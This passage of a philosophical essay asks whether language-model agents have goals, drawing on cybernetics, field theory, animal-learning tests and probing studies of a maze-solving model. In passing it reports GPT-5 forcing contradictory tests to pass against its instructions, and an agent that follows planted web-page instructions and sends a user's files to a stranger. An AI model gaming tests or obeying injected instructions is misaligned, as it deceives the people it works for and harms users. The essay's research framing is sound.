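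The trained model alone is a function from messages to commands. It is like a card that lists a rudder angle for each bearing, which may be accurate but doesn't steer the ship. Persistence doesn't apply to a function, because nothing can push it off course. At most, we can say that the model would return a suitable command for each of several messages. That is part of Sommerhoff's directive correlation, but the obstacles and the outcome lie outside the model.

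A run can contain feedback even without tools, because the model's output becomes part of its next input. If the model writes out a calculation, finds a mistake and corrects it, both the mistake and the correction it prompts occur within the run. Information about the server, however, can reach the run only through the scaffold.

In the whole loop, the comparison can bypass the model altogether. Consider a scaffold that tests the model's code and asks for another version until one passes, up to ten times. Suppose the model ignores the test reports, and each version has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

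1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The loop nearly always reaches its goal, although no attempt uses the previous one. The successful programs may also differ from one another, and an observer could mistake this for plasticity in the model.

Wang and colleagues describe the loop with two formulas:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the accumulated text at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action that the model, π, selects based on that text, and *o*ₜ is the result of the action. The function *f* adds the action and the result to the text. They say that, in cybernetic terms, the text is the state of the system, the model is the regulator and the result is the feedback.

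An ordinary control loop can be written as *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*), where *u* is the correction, *y* is the system's output, *r* is the desired value and *K* sets the strength of the correction. The formulas for the agent have no separate *r*. The task is part of the text *c*, which also contains every command and error message so far. Because the agent's instructions and readings are in the same text, a reading can affect what the agent pursues, whereas a thermostat's readings cannot move its dial.

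Wang and colleagues argue that goals drift because the original task has less influence on the agent as results and error messages accumulate. They recommend repeating the task at intervals, keeping an explicit record of the current goals and monitoring the agent for departures from them. If the scaffold does these things, some of the agent's persistence belongs to the scaffold. They also recommend a slower process that revises the goal when it proves inadequate, perhaps by asking a person. The loop that determines the goal would then include the user.

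### Guidance from a surrounding field

Daniel McShea, who devised the measures *P* and *Q* with Lee, treats the surroundings as essential. McShea (2012) argued in *Upper-directed systems* that food-seeking organisms, thermostats, torpedoes and developing embryos all consist of something that moves within a larger containing structure, which he calls a field. A sea turtle, for example, learns the magnetic field of the beach where it hatches and uses the earth's field to return there as an adult. It can start from hundreds of miles away, and it corrects its direction if a current carries it off course. Its brain is essential, but the field provides the information about where it is.

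McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, requires a field to be physical, extend well beyond any one point, and stay stable for a long time compared with the movements it guides. It need not be continuous, so a set of waypoints leading ships into a harbour counts. One billiard ball striking another does not count, because its effect is local. A field also guides only things that can respond to it. For example, bacteria of one species swim up a chemical gradient that another species ignores.

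McShea grants that his account and the feedback account agree about how a homing torpedo works, but they differ about what directs it. The feedback account emphasises the torpedo's electronics, whereas McShea emphasises the sound spreading from the ship, without which the electronics would have no information about where the ship is. He also imagines a car that reaches its destination by following a stored list of every turn of the wheel. Such a car is possible, but the slightest error would ruin the journey.

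A language-model agent's task prompt is more like a turtle's memory of its home beach than like the magnetic field the turtle navigates by. The turtle can use the earth's field to find its way because the field varies from place to place. Like a field, the prompt is available however far the work has strayed, but it does not vary with the work. A request for working charts stays the same when the package is missing or the code has a fault. Error messages and test results are more like the magnetic field, because they vary with the state of the files.

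McShea could reply that some fields give only general guidance. He counts an advertisement for home loans as a field, although it steers people toward buying a house without specifying which one. On that view, the prompt is also a field, but a vague one. The comparison with the turtle is loose in another way, because the model is not physically inside the prompt or the files. The state of the work, rather than the model, moves toward the goal.

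The same surroundings can also guide one model but not another. When Menon and colleagues gave models a badly run investment fund, only some of them corrected it. Whether the loop corrects the fund therefore depends on the model as well as on the record it inherits.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish goal-directedness from self-directedness. They hold that a system's degree of agency depends on how many fields it contains and how deeply they are nested. An agent that writes a plan into its own record and later returns to it has made something like an internal field. An agent whose scaffold writes the plan has less claim to self-direction, even if both agents take the same steps.

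### How much the theory admits

McShea accepts that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to a small degree, a conclusion Nagel tried hard to avoid. He also argues that most large-scale evolutionary trends would count as goal-directed if they occurred for the reasons biologists have proposed. One of his examples is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar. It colonised the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago and evolved into a flightless form, probably because the island had no predators. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the same species colonised it a second time and again became flightless. McShea treats the island's ecology as a field that twice guided the lineage to the same end. He does not think this outcome was intended or inevitable.

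The theory does exclude some trends. If birds began near the smallest size at which a bird can survive, their average size could only rise as new species appeared. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because the lower limit is physical. If a group of animals begins with no limbs, its average number of limbs can also only rise, but he does not count this trend because the limit of zero is mathematical. The two trends could look the same on a graph, so an observer would have to know what caused them to tell them apart.

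In *Living systems are targeted*, Garcia-Valdecasas (2025) objects that field theory still describes too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes terminal processes, which simply run toward greater disorder, from targeted processes, which use those same tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. Coffee cooling would be a terminal process, and an animal using energy from food to keep itself alive would be a targeted one. In his view, living systems also generate their own sources of guidance.

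McShea replies that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so the ball can have very little of it and an embryo a great deal. He also says he is making an empirical claim about the structure of the goal-directed systems we know of, not defining goal-directedness, so a single odd case cannot refute him. But these replies make the theory less useful for deciding whether an agent has a goal at all. McShea says that if someone moves a balloon ten feet north, the balloon's wall directs each gas atom inside it, because the atoms end up, on average, ten feet north of wherever they started. If that is enough for goal-directedness, almost any agent will qualify. The theory is more useful for the narrower question of where an agent's guidance comes from.

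### Removing parts of the scaffold

An experimenter can investigate that question with an ablation, which means keeping the model and removing parts of the scaffold. The table shows what to expect if persistence comes mainly from the run or mainly from the scaffold.

| Part removed | Persistence comes from the run | Persistence comes from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reminder of the goal | The agent keeps to the task | The agent drifts as the text grows |
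| Error messages | The agent checks whether its command worked | The agent continues as though it had worked |
| Automatic retry | The model asks for another attempt or finds another route | The agent stops at the first failure |

The row about error messages needs care, because an agent that cannot check its work will fail whatever its goal is, just as a torpedo that cannot hear the ship will miss it. The experimenter should remove the message but leave the evidence, so the agent can still look for the downloaded file.

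Removing one part at a time is also not enough. Suppose the agent finishes 80 per cent of its tasks with the full scaffold, 78 per cent without the reminder, 76 per cent without the retry, and only 40 per cent with neither. Each part makes up for the loss of the other, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters much. With three parts, there are eight combinations to test.

Some published results bear on parts of this test. Sethi and colleagues made a failed tool report success, which is close to removing the error messages, and the model's answers became less honest. Liu and colleagues told agents that had stopped to keep exploring, which is the reverse of removing a retry, and it helped most of them very little. This result is also a reason for caution about the 97 per cent calculated above, which assumed independent attempts, because a model that fails once may well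 fail again for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues attribute the performance gains from scaffolds to better feedback. But the scaffolds may also have supplied clearer prompts or better tools, so the overall gain does not show which part produced it. The studies by Sethi, Liu and their colleagues used different models and tasks, so their results cannot be combined into a complete ablation.

If persistence survived the removal of all three parts, we could attribute it to the run. We would need more evidence to attribute it to the trained model, because the wording of the prompt might be responsible. The same model would have to find other routes under many prompts and in many scaffolds where other models did not. It would then have the tendency even when not exercising it, as a sleeping person still has a skill.

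### Goals that come from a designer

Another objection is that neither the model nor the loop has goals of its own. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argued in 2013 that a designer or user gives an artefact such as a thermostat its purpose, whereas an organism's purposes are internal, because the products of its parts help to maintain the whole. López-Díaz and Gershenson build on his argument in *A Matter of Time* (2026). They conclude that persistence is not enough for agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. If agency required only a state that an observer could pick out as preferred, we could not distinguish norms that a system generates from functions that a user imposes. They do not think this distinction alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

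Nahas objects to the cybernetic approach for a similar reason. In his view, the purposes of artefacts depend on the agents who make or use them, so artefacts cannot be the model for explaining the purposes of organisms.

Barandiaran and Rama give the objection more detail through their three requirements for teleological behaviour:

1. The behaviour must begin in relation to a goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note while walking was not walking in order to find it, though bending down to pick it up does have that goal. The cause need not be wholly internal, so an agent could meet this requirement even though a user's request starts its run.
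2. The behaviour must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. Some agents do this in some settings.
3. The behaviour must end in a meaningful way. After a failure, the system may try a better or different method, or give up and turn to another goal that fits its wider ones. Repeating the same action regardless of the result does not count, as when a faulty washing machine keeps running the same cycle.

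Agents can produce much of the pattern in the third requirement. Barandiaran and Rama describe a guest who looks for ginger ale in the refrigerator, the pantry and a shop before finding it in a café. An agent that tries the server, then the disk, and then writes its own charting code behaves similarly. But Barandiaran and Rama also require that failure matter to the system. A robot that halts after a task may be indifferent to whether it succeeded, whereas a person who gives up feels frustration or relief, which affects what they do next.

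A language-model agent falls short of this standard. When a run ends, the model's parameters are the same whether the task succeeded or failed. After a failure, a scaffold with memory can carry a record of it into later runs, and training can adjust the parameters. Both change what the agent does next, but neither makes its continued existence depend on its success, unless somebody arranges that too.

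"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) holds that a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself, unlike a gun or a clock. This is compatible with Nicholson's argument, which concerns where a goal came from, while the 1943 paper concerns whether behaviour is directed at it. A soldier may march toward a bridge only because a general ordered it. If he finds the road flooded and goes round by the hills, his marching is still directed at the bridge. Similarly, a torpedo that is already running would go on following its target even if everyone who built and launched it had died. A knife has a purpose that its maker gave it, but it does nothing when nobody is holding it.

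Having a goal that came from outside does not disqualify the torpedo, because organisms did not choose their basic goals either. Natural selection gave the swallow its tendency to fly south. The critics can reply that flying south helps to keep the swallow alive, whereas a torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds. But this difference does not rule out that the torpedo's course is directed at the ship. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die soon afterwards, and their journey is clearly goal-directed. Self-maintenance may explain why an organism has goals that matter to it, but behaviour can be directed at an end that does nothing to maintain the individual.

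The distinction matters more for language-model agents than for torpedoes, because the goal an agent is given and the goal its behaviour serves can differ. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 often forced contradictory tests to pass although its instructions forbade it. The instructions were therefore not enough to identify the agent's goal, as they would have been if its goals were simply its user's. Training may have produced the tendency to make tests pass, but that would not make passing them the user's goal.

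## Whether varied means require a represented goal

Training can give an agent a tendency to find ways round obstacles, and the tendency may work without any representation of the end it reaches. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* show how this can happen. They take detours round obstacles to reach their prey, even if they lose sight of it on the way. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning, although the spider appears to scan the terrain carefully before it sets off. It chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this rule takes it to the prey by the most direct route.

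A represented goal is a goal encoded in an internal state that helps to cause the behaviour. The spider's detour resembles Romeo's at the wall, but the rule that produces it concerns lines, not prey. If the spider can get round an obstacle without a represented goal, perhaps an agent that searches the disk after a failed download can do so too.

### A state like wanting

Woodfield's internalist theory treats wanting as the central case of goal-directedness and extends the concept to inner states sufficiently like wanting. Nagel's tadpole example counts against this extension, because the tadpole's genes contain nothing much like a desire.

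Okasha accepts this objection but suggests keeping the inner state and dropping the claim that it resembles a desire. The system would then work as Adams thought a thermostat does, by comparing a representation of its goal with its actual state. Cognitive scientists already ascribe unconscious representations to parts of organisms, so this proposal does not require a conscious mind. It covers the tadpole only if genes can represent an adult form, which is more controversial.

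A language-model agent's input includes the user's request, but it may include other requests too. If a user asks an agent to translate a letter that orders fifty chairs, the agent should translate the order without placing it. Woodfield's comparison with wanting helps identify which request directs the agent, because we can recognise a want by the behaviour that depends on it. Someone who wants milk will try different ways of getting it, and will stop trying if they no longer want it. Experimenters can look for both patterns in an agent's behaviour.

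In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett takes the opposite approach to Woodfield and places the theory of belief and desire inside a broader theory of goals. An animal has eating as its goal if it does whatever is within its power whenever that would soon lead to its eating. For example, it kills or climbs when doing so would lead to eating. This generalisation doesn't mention desire, but it fails whenever the animal cannot tell that an action would work, just as an agent cannot use a copy of a package it has no information about. Repairing it probably requires something like belief.

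### Wright's two conditions

Larry Wright, who described the plankton, gave an account in 1976 that mentions neither beliefs nor desires. As Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, states it, a system *S* does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Suppose someone opens a window and a trapped wasp flies out. Opening windows tends to let wasps out, so the first condition holds. If the person opened the window only because the room was stuffy, the second condition fails, so they did not open it for the sake of the wasp's escape. The account has trouble with impossible goals, such as squaring the circle, because no behaviour tends to bring them about.

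Most of the disagreement has been over the word "because". Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, reports that Ruth Millikan thought it made sense only as a reference to the past. On her version, *B* occurs now because earlier instances of *B* tended to bring about *G*. Wright rejected the change, and Millikan complained that he had not explained how a truth about the present case could cause something else in the present. Koons replies that the tendency of things like *B* to bring about *G* is a general fact about how the world works, and that such facts can help explain present conditions.

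The choice matters for an agent that finds a workaround nobody has used before. On Millikan's version, it is hard to say that the agent uses the workaround for the sake of finishing the task, because there are no earlier instances of its use. If the agent uses it because it has worked out that it will succeed, the second condition seems to hold in the present, but it holds because the agent represents the goal.

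The two conditions may also be too broad. Koons gives the example of ice that keeps a crevice in a rock open and stays there because it tends to do so, yet the ice hardly has a purpose. For functions, Woodfield would add that the result must do the organism good, and ice has no good to promote. But he rejected a similar requirement for behaviour because of the calf that sucks the cow's tail, so the requirement doesn't help us decide what an agent's goal is.

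### Habits from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a training program scores what a model does and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose that, when a route is blocked in training, the model either tries another route, with probability *p*, or stops. In the simplest method, the average adjustment to its tendency to try another route is proportional to

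*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *s*)

where *a* is the average score for trying another route and *s* is the average score for stopping. If *p* is between 0 and 1, the tendency grows when *a* is greater than *s* and shrinks when it is smaller. Suppose other routes work 40 per cent of the time, and the program gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for a failure or for stopping. Then *a* − *s* is 0.4 and the tendency grows. If the program gave 0.5 for an honest report of the problem, *a* − *s* would be −0.1 and the tendency would shrink.

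A trained habit of trying alternatives therefore meets both of Wright's conditions in Millikan's version. Trying alternatives tends to earn a high score, and the model does it because earlier attempts earned high scores. On this account, we can also identify the end more precisely than we could from the behaviour alone. If the score came from running tests, the habit exists for the sake of passing tests, even if the developers hoped for correct software and the code that passed was usually correct.

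To apply this, an observer needs to know how the developers scored the model, which they may not publish. Models also learn much of what they do by predicting human text. Programmers have often described trying a second method after the first failed, and a model may reproduce this pattern even if no program ever scored the result. Wright's conditions then hold for the programmers, but only indirectly for the model.

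A habit that meets the conditions may still continue where it is useless. An agent might search the disk for a package after every failed download, even after an error message that no copy exists. Training explains why it searches, but nothing in the agent has to register that searching is now pointless. On Wright's account, then, behaviour can have an end without a represented goal. Psychologists who study animal learning use a stricter test.

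### Food that the rat no longer wants

Okasha summarises two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for separating goal-directed actions from habits. The goal criterion requires the action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. The instrumental criterion requires it to be sensitive to the causal relation between action and outcome, so the animal can learn when food starts to depend on a different action.

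Outcome devaluation tests the goal criterion. The classic experiment goes as follows:

1. Psychologists train a hungry rat to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, they let it eat the same food and then give it a drug that makes it ill, until it refuses the food.
3. They return it to the lever, deliver no food, and count how often it presses.

A second group of rats gets the drug at a different time and still likes the food. If the rats that refuse the food press less than this group, their pressing depends on what the food is now worth to them. If they press as much, they are acting from habit. The experimenters withhold food at the end because getting the unpleasant food after pressing could teach a rat to stop, even if it had been pressing from habit.

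Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. But rats trained for much longer often go on pressing a lever for food they refuse to eat. The movement is the same in both cases and past rewards explain it, so Millikan's version of Wright's conditions does not distinguish them.

Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too demanding, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new causal relation. He also doubts that anyone can state fully explicit behavioural criteria for such states. That is a reason not to treat devaluation as a definition of wanting, but devaluation is still a good test of one thing wanting involves.

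### Cancelling an agent's task

For an agent, the finished task is the equivalent of the food. Suppose the package server is down and the agent has started writing its own charting code. The experimenter makes the charts worthless and checks whether the agent continues.

Telling the agent to stop would be a weak test, because it may have learned to obey the latest instruction, and nobody tells the rat to stop pressing. A better test leaves the request unchanged and lets the agent come across a notice that the company has dropped charts from its reports. If the agent stops, or asks whether the user still wants the charts, its workaround depends on the value of the outcome. If it carries on, the result is less clear, since it may reasonably treat the request as still in force. The experimenter should therefore run both tests, and a third with an irrelevant notice to check whether any notice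 would interrupt the work. The scaffold must also not send the agent back whenever the charts fail a test, because the persistence may then come from the scaffold's loop rather than the agent.

ImpossibleBench and the experiments with blocked tools left the task in force, so they do not show whether a workaround would stop once the task no longer applied. The investment fund that Arike and colleagues simulated comes closer to testing this, because in some runs there was no longer a reason to buy for profit once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini's drift in those runs is somewhat like the behaviour of the rat that had long training. But reaching that size only removed the value of a goal and did not interrupt a workaround.

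The mazes of Arghal and colleagues test something closer to the instrumental criterion. When a locked door blocked the way, their model, GPT-OSS-20B, fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, it usually left the key alone. The goal stayed the same and only the key's usefulness changed, so this is not a devaluation test. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the remaining pickups reflect the model's training, where keys often mean progress in a game. The instructions, which explained at length how keys open doors, may also have contributed.

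### Looking for the goal inside a model

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal states. Their main task was a square maze of 7 to 15 cells a side, printed as text with letters marking the agent and the goal. The model could see the whole maze and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. They made ten mazes for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each maze. It always chose an optimal step in open grids, but did so only 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to its success or accuracy.

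They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Given the activations at the end of the prompt and the coordinates of a cell, a probe predicted what was in the cell and was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually found the goal, but it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two steps out, even in the largest mazes. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1 per cent of the time in the mazes where the first probe did best, so the activations contain a rough map of the maze, but one that is hard to read.

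To test whether the model acted on this map, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best steps for the map the probe had read. The model's steps matched these 82.5 per cent of the time. Of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent would have been right if the map were accurate. They conclude that many failures come from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Tugby suggested the same about the bird of prey among strange shadows.

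The real maze, however, predicted about 87 per cent of the model's steps, averaged over the five sizes, which was slightly more than the map did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps predicted more steps than the real maze did. Some of that gain may arise simply because more candidates give each step more chances to match.

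Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned about its move, and 66.5 per cent using activations from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. At best, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Although reasoning made the next move easier to decode, it made the map harder to decode, lowering the probe's accuracy from 75 to 60 per cent.

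A probe can read information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues tested for use with activation patching, copying activations into the original run from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Copying a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze's text is close to showing the model a different maze, and replacing those just before the answer may carry over a decision already made. The experiments therefore did not isolate an internal state that represents the goal and steers the model toward it. Arghal and colleagues call the patching preliminary and leave the causal link as an open problem.

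The map shows where the goal's letter is, but a model that had to avoid that cell might have the same map. An experimenter could test this by keeping the maze and changing the instruction to "avoid the goal cell". If the map stayed the same while the steps changed, something outside the map would have to make the cell a goal for the model.

The study covered one fairly small model, set to low reasoning effort, in mazes it could see completely. When the researchers hid parts of the maze, the model doubled back and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same, and the researchers left that setting out of the study. An agent on a real computer faces something more like the partly hidden maze, because it finds out what is on the disk only by looking.

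### Whether goals are found or attributed

If nobody has found a state that represents the goal, there may be nothing to find. Okasha considers whether statements that attribute goals to organisms state objective facts, express an anthropomorphic bias, or serve as a useful heuristic without being literally true. He takes the bias seriously because psychologists have found that people see intention and purpose where there is none, from an early age. He thinks goal-directedness in general is objective only if goal-directed processes share some internal mechanism, and the most promising candidate is a representation of the goal that helps to produce them.

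Suppose developers have watched an agent deal with a hundred failed downloads and want to know what it will do when the licence for the charting package expires for the first time. If an internal state represents working charts and controls what the agent does, they can expect it to look for a way to get charts without the licence, and to stop all its workarounds if that state changes. If talk of its goal describes only a bias, the hundred runs show how it responds to failed downloads but are little evidence of how it will respond to an expired licence. The developers should then expect it to fail in odd ways, as *Portia* presumably would if an experimenter put the horizontal lines in misleading places.

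On the heuristic option, the developers would predict from the goal but check each new kind of obstacle. Okasha adds that the heuristic works only when the system's activities mostly serve one overall end. A liver fluke that infects an ant needs a sheep to eat the ant, and every evening it makes the ant climb a blade of grass and clamp itself to the tip. For the rest of the day, the ant forages normally. A biologist who treats the infected ant as one agent with one aim will misunderstand what it does. Developers could make the same mistake with an AI agent that reads a web page containing planted instructions. The agent might do nearly all of its user's task and also send the user's files to a stranger, and no single goal would predict both.

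Dennett treats predictive success as the main question. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. To take this intentional stance toward an agent is to work out what it would do if it believed the information in its input and wanted the task done. According to Okasha, Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between really having such states and behaving as if one had them. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that measures of goal-directedness depend on the observer's framework is broadly similar.

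The developers can test the stance by predicting how the agent will respond to many new obstacles, first from its supposed goal and then from a record of its past responses. If the predictions from the goal are more accurate, the developers have a good reason to use the stance. But the stance alone gives them no reason to expect that the agent has a single internal state they could read or alter.

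Okasha points out that no behavioural experiment could distinguish an animal that really has intentions from one that behaves in every way as if it did. With a language model, researchers can also change its activations and run it again from the same point. If changing one state redirected every workaround at once, for example toward a table instead of charts, that would be evidence of a represented goal that behaviour alone could not supply. Dennett could accept this result too, since knowing about that state would improve predictions of the agent.
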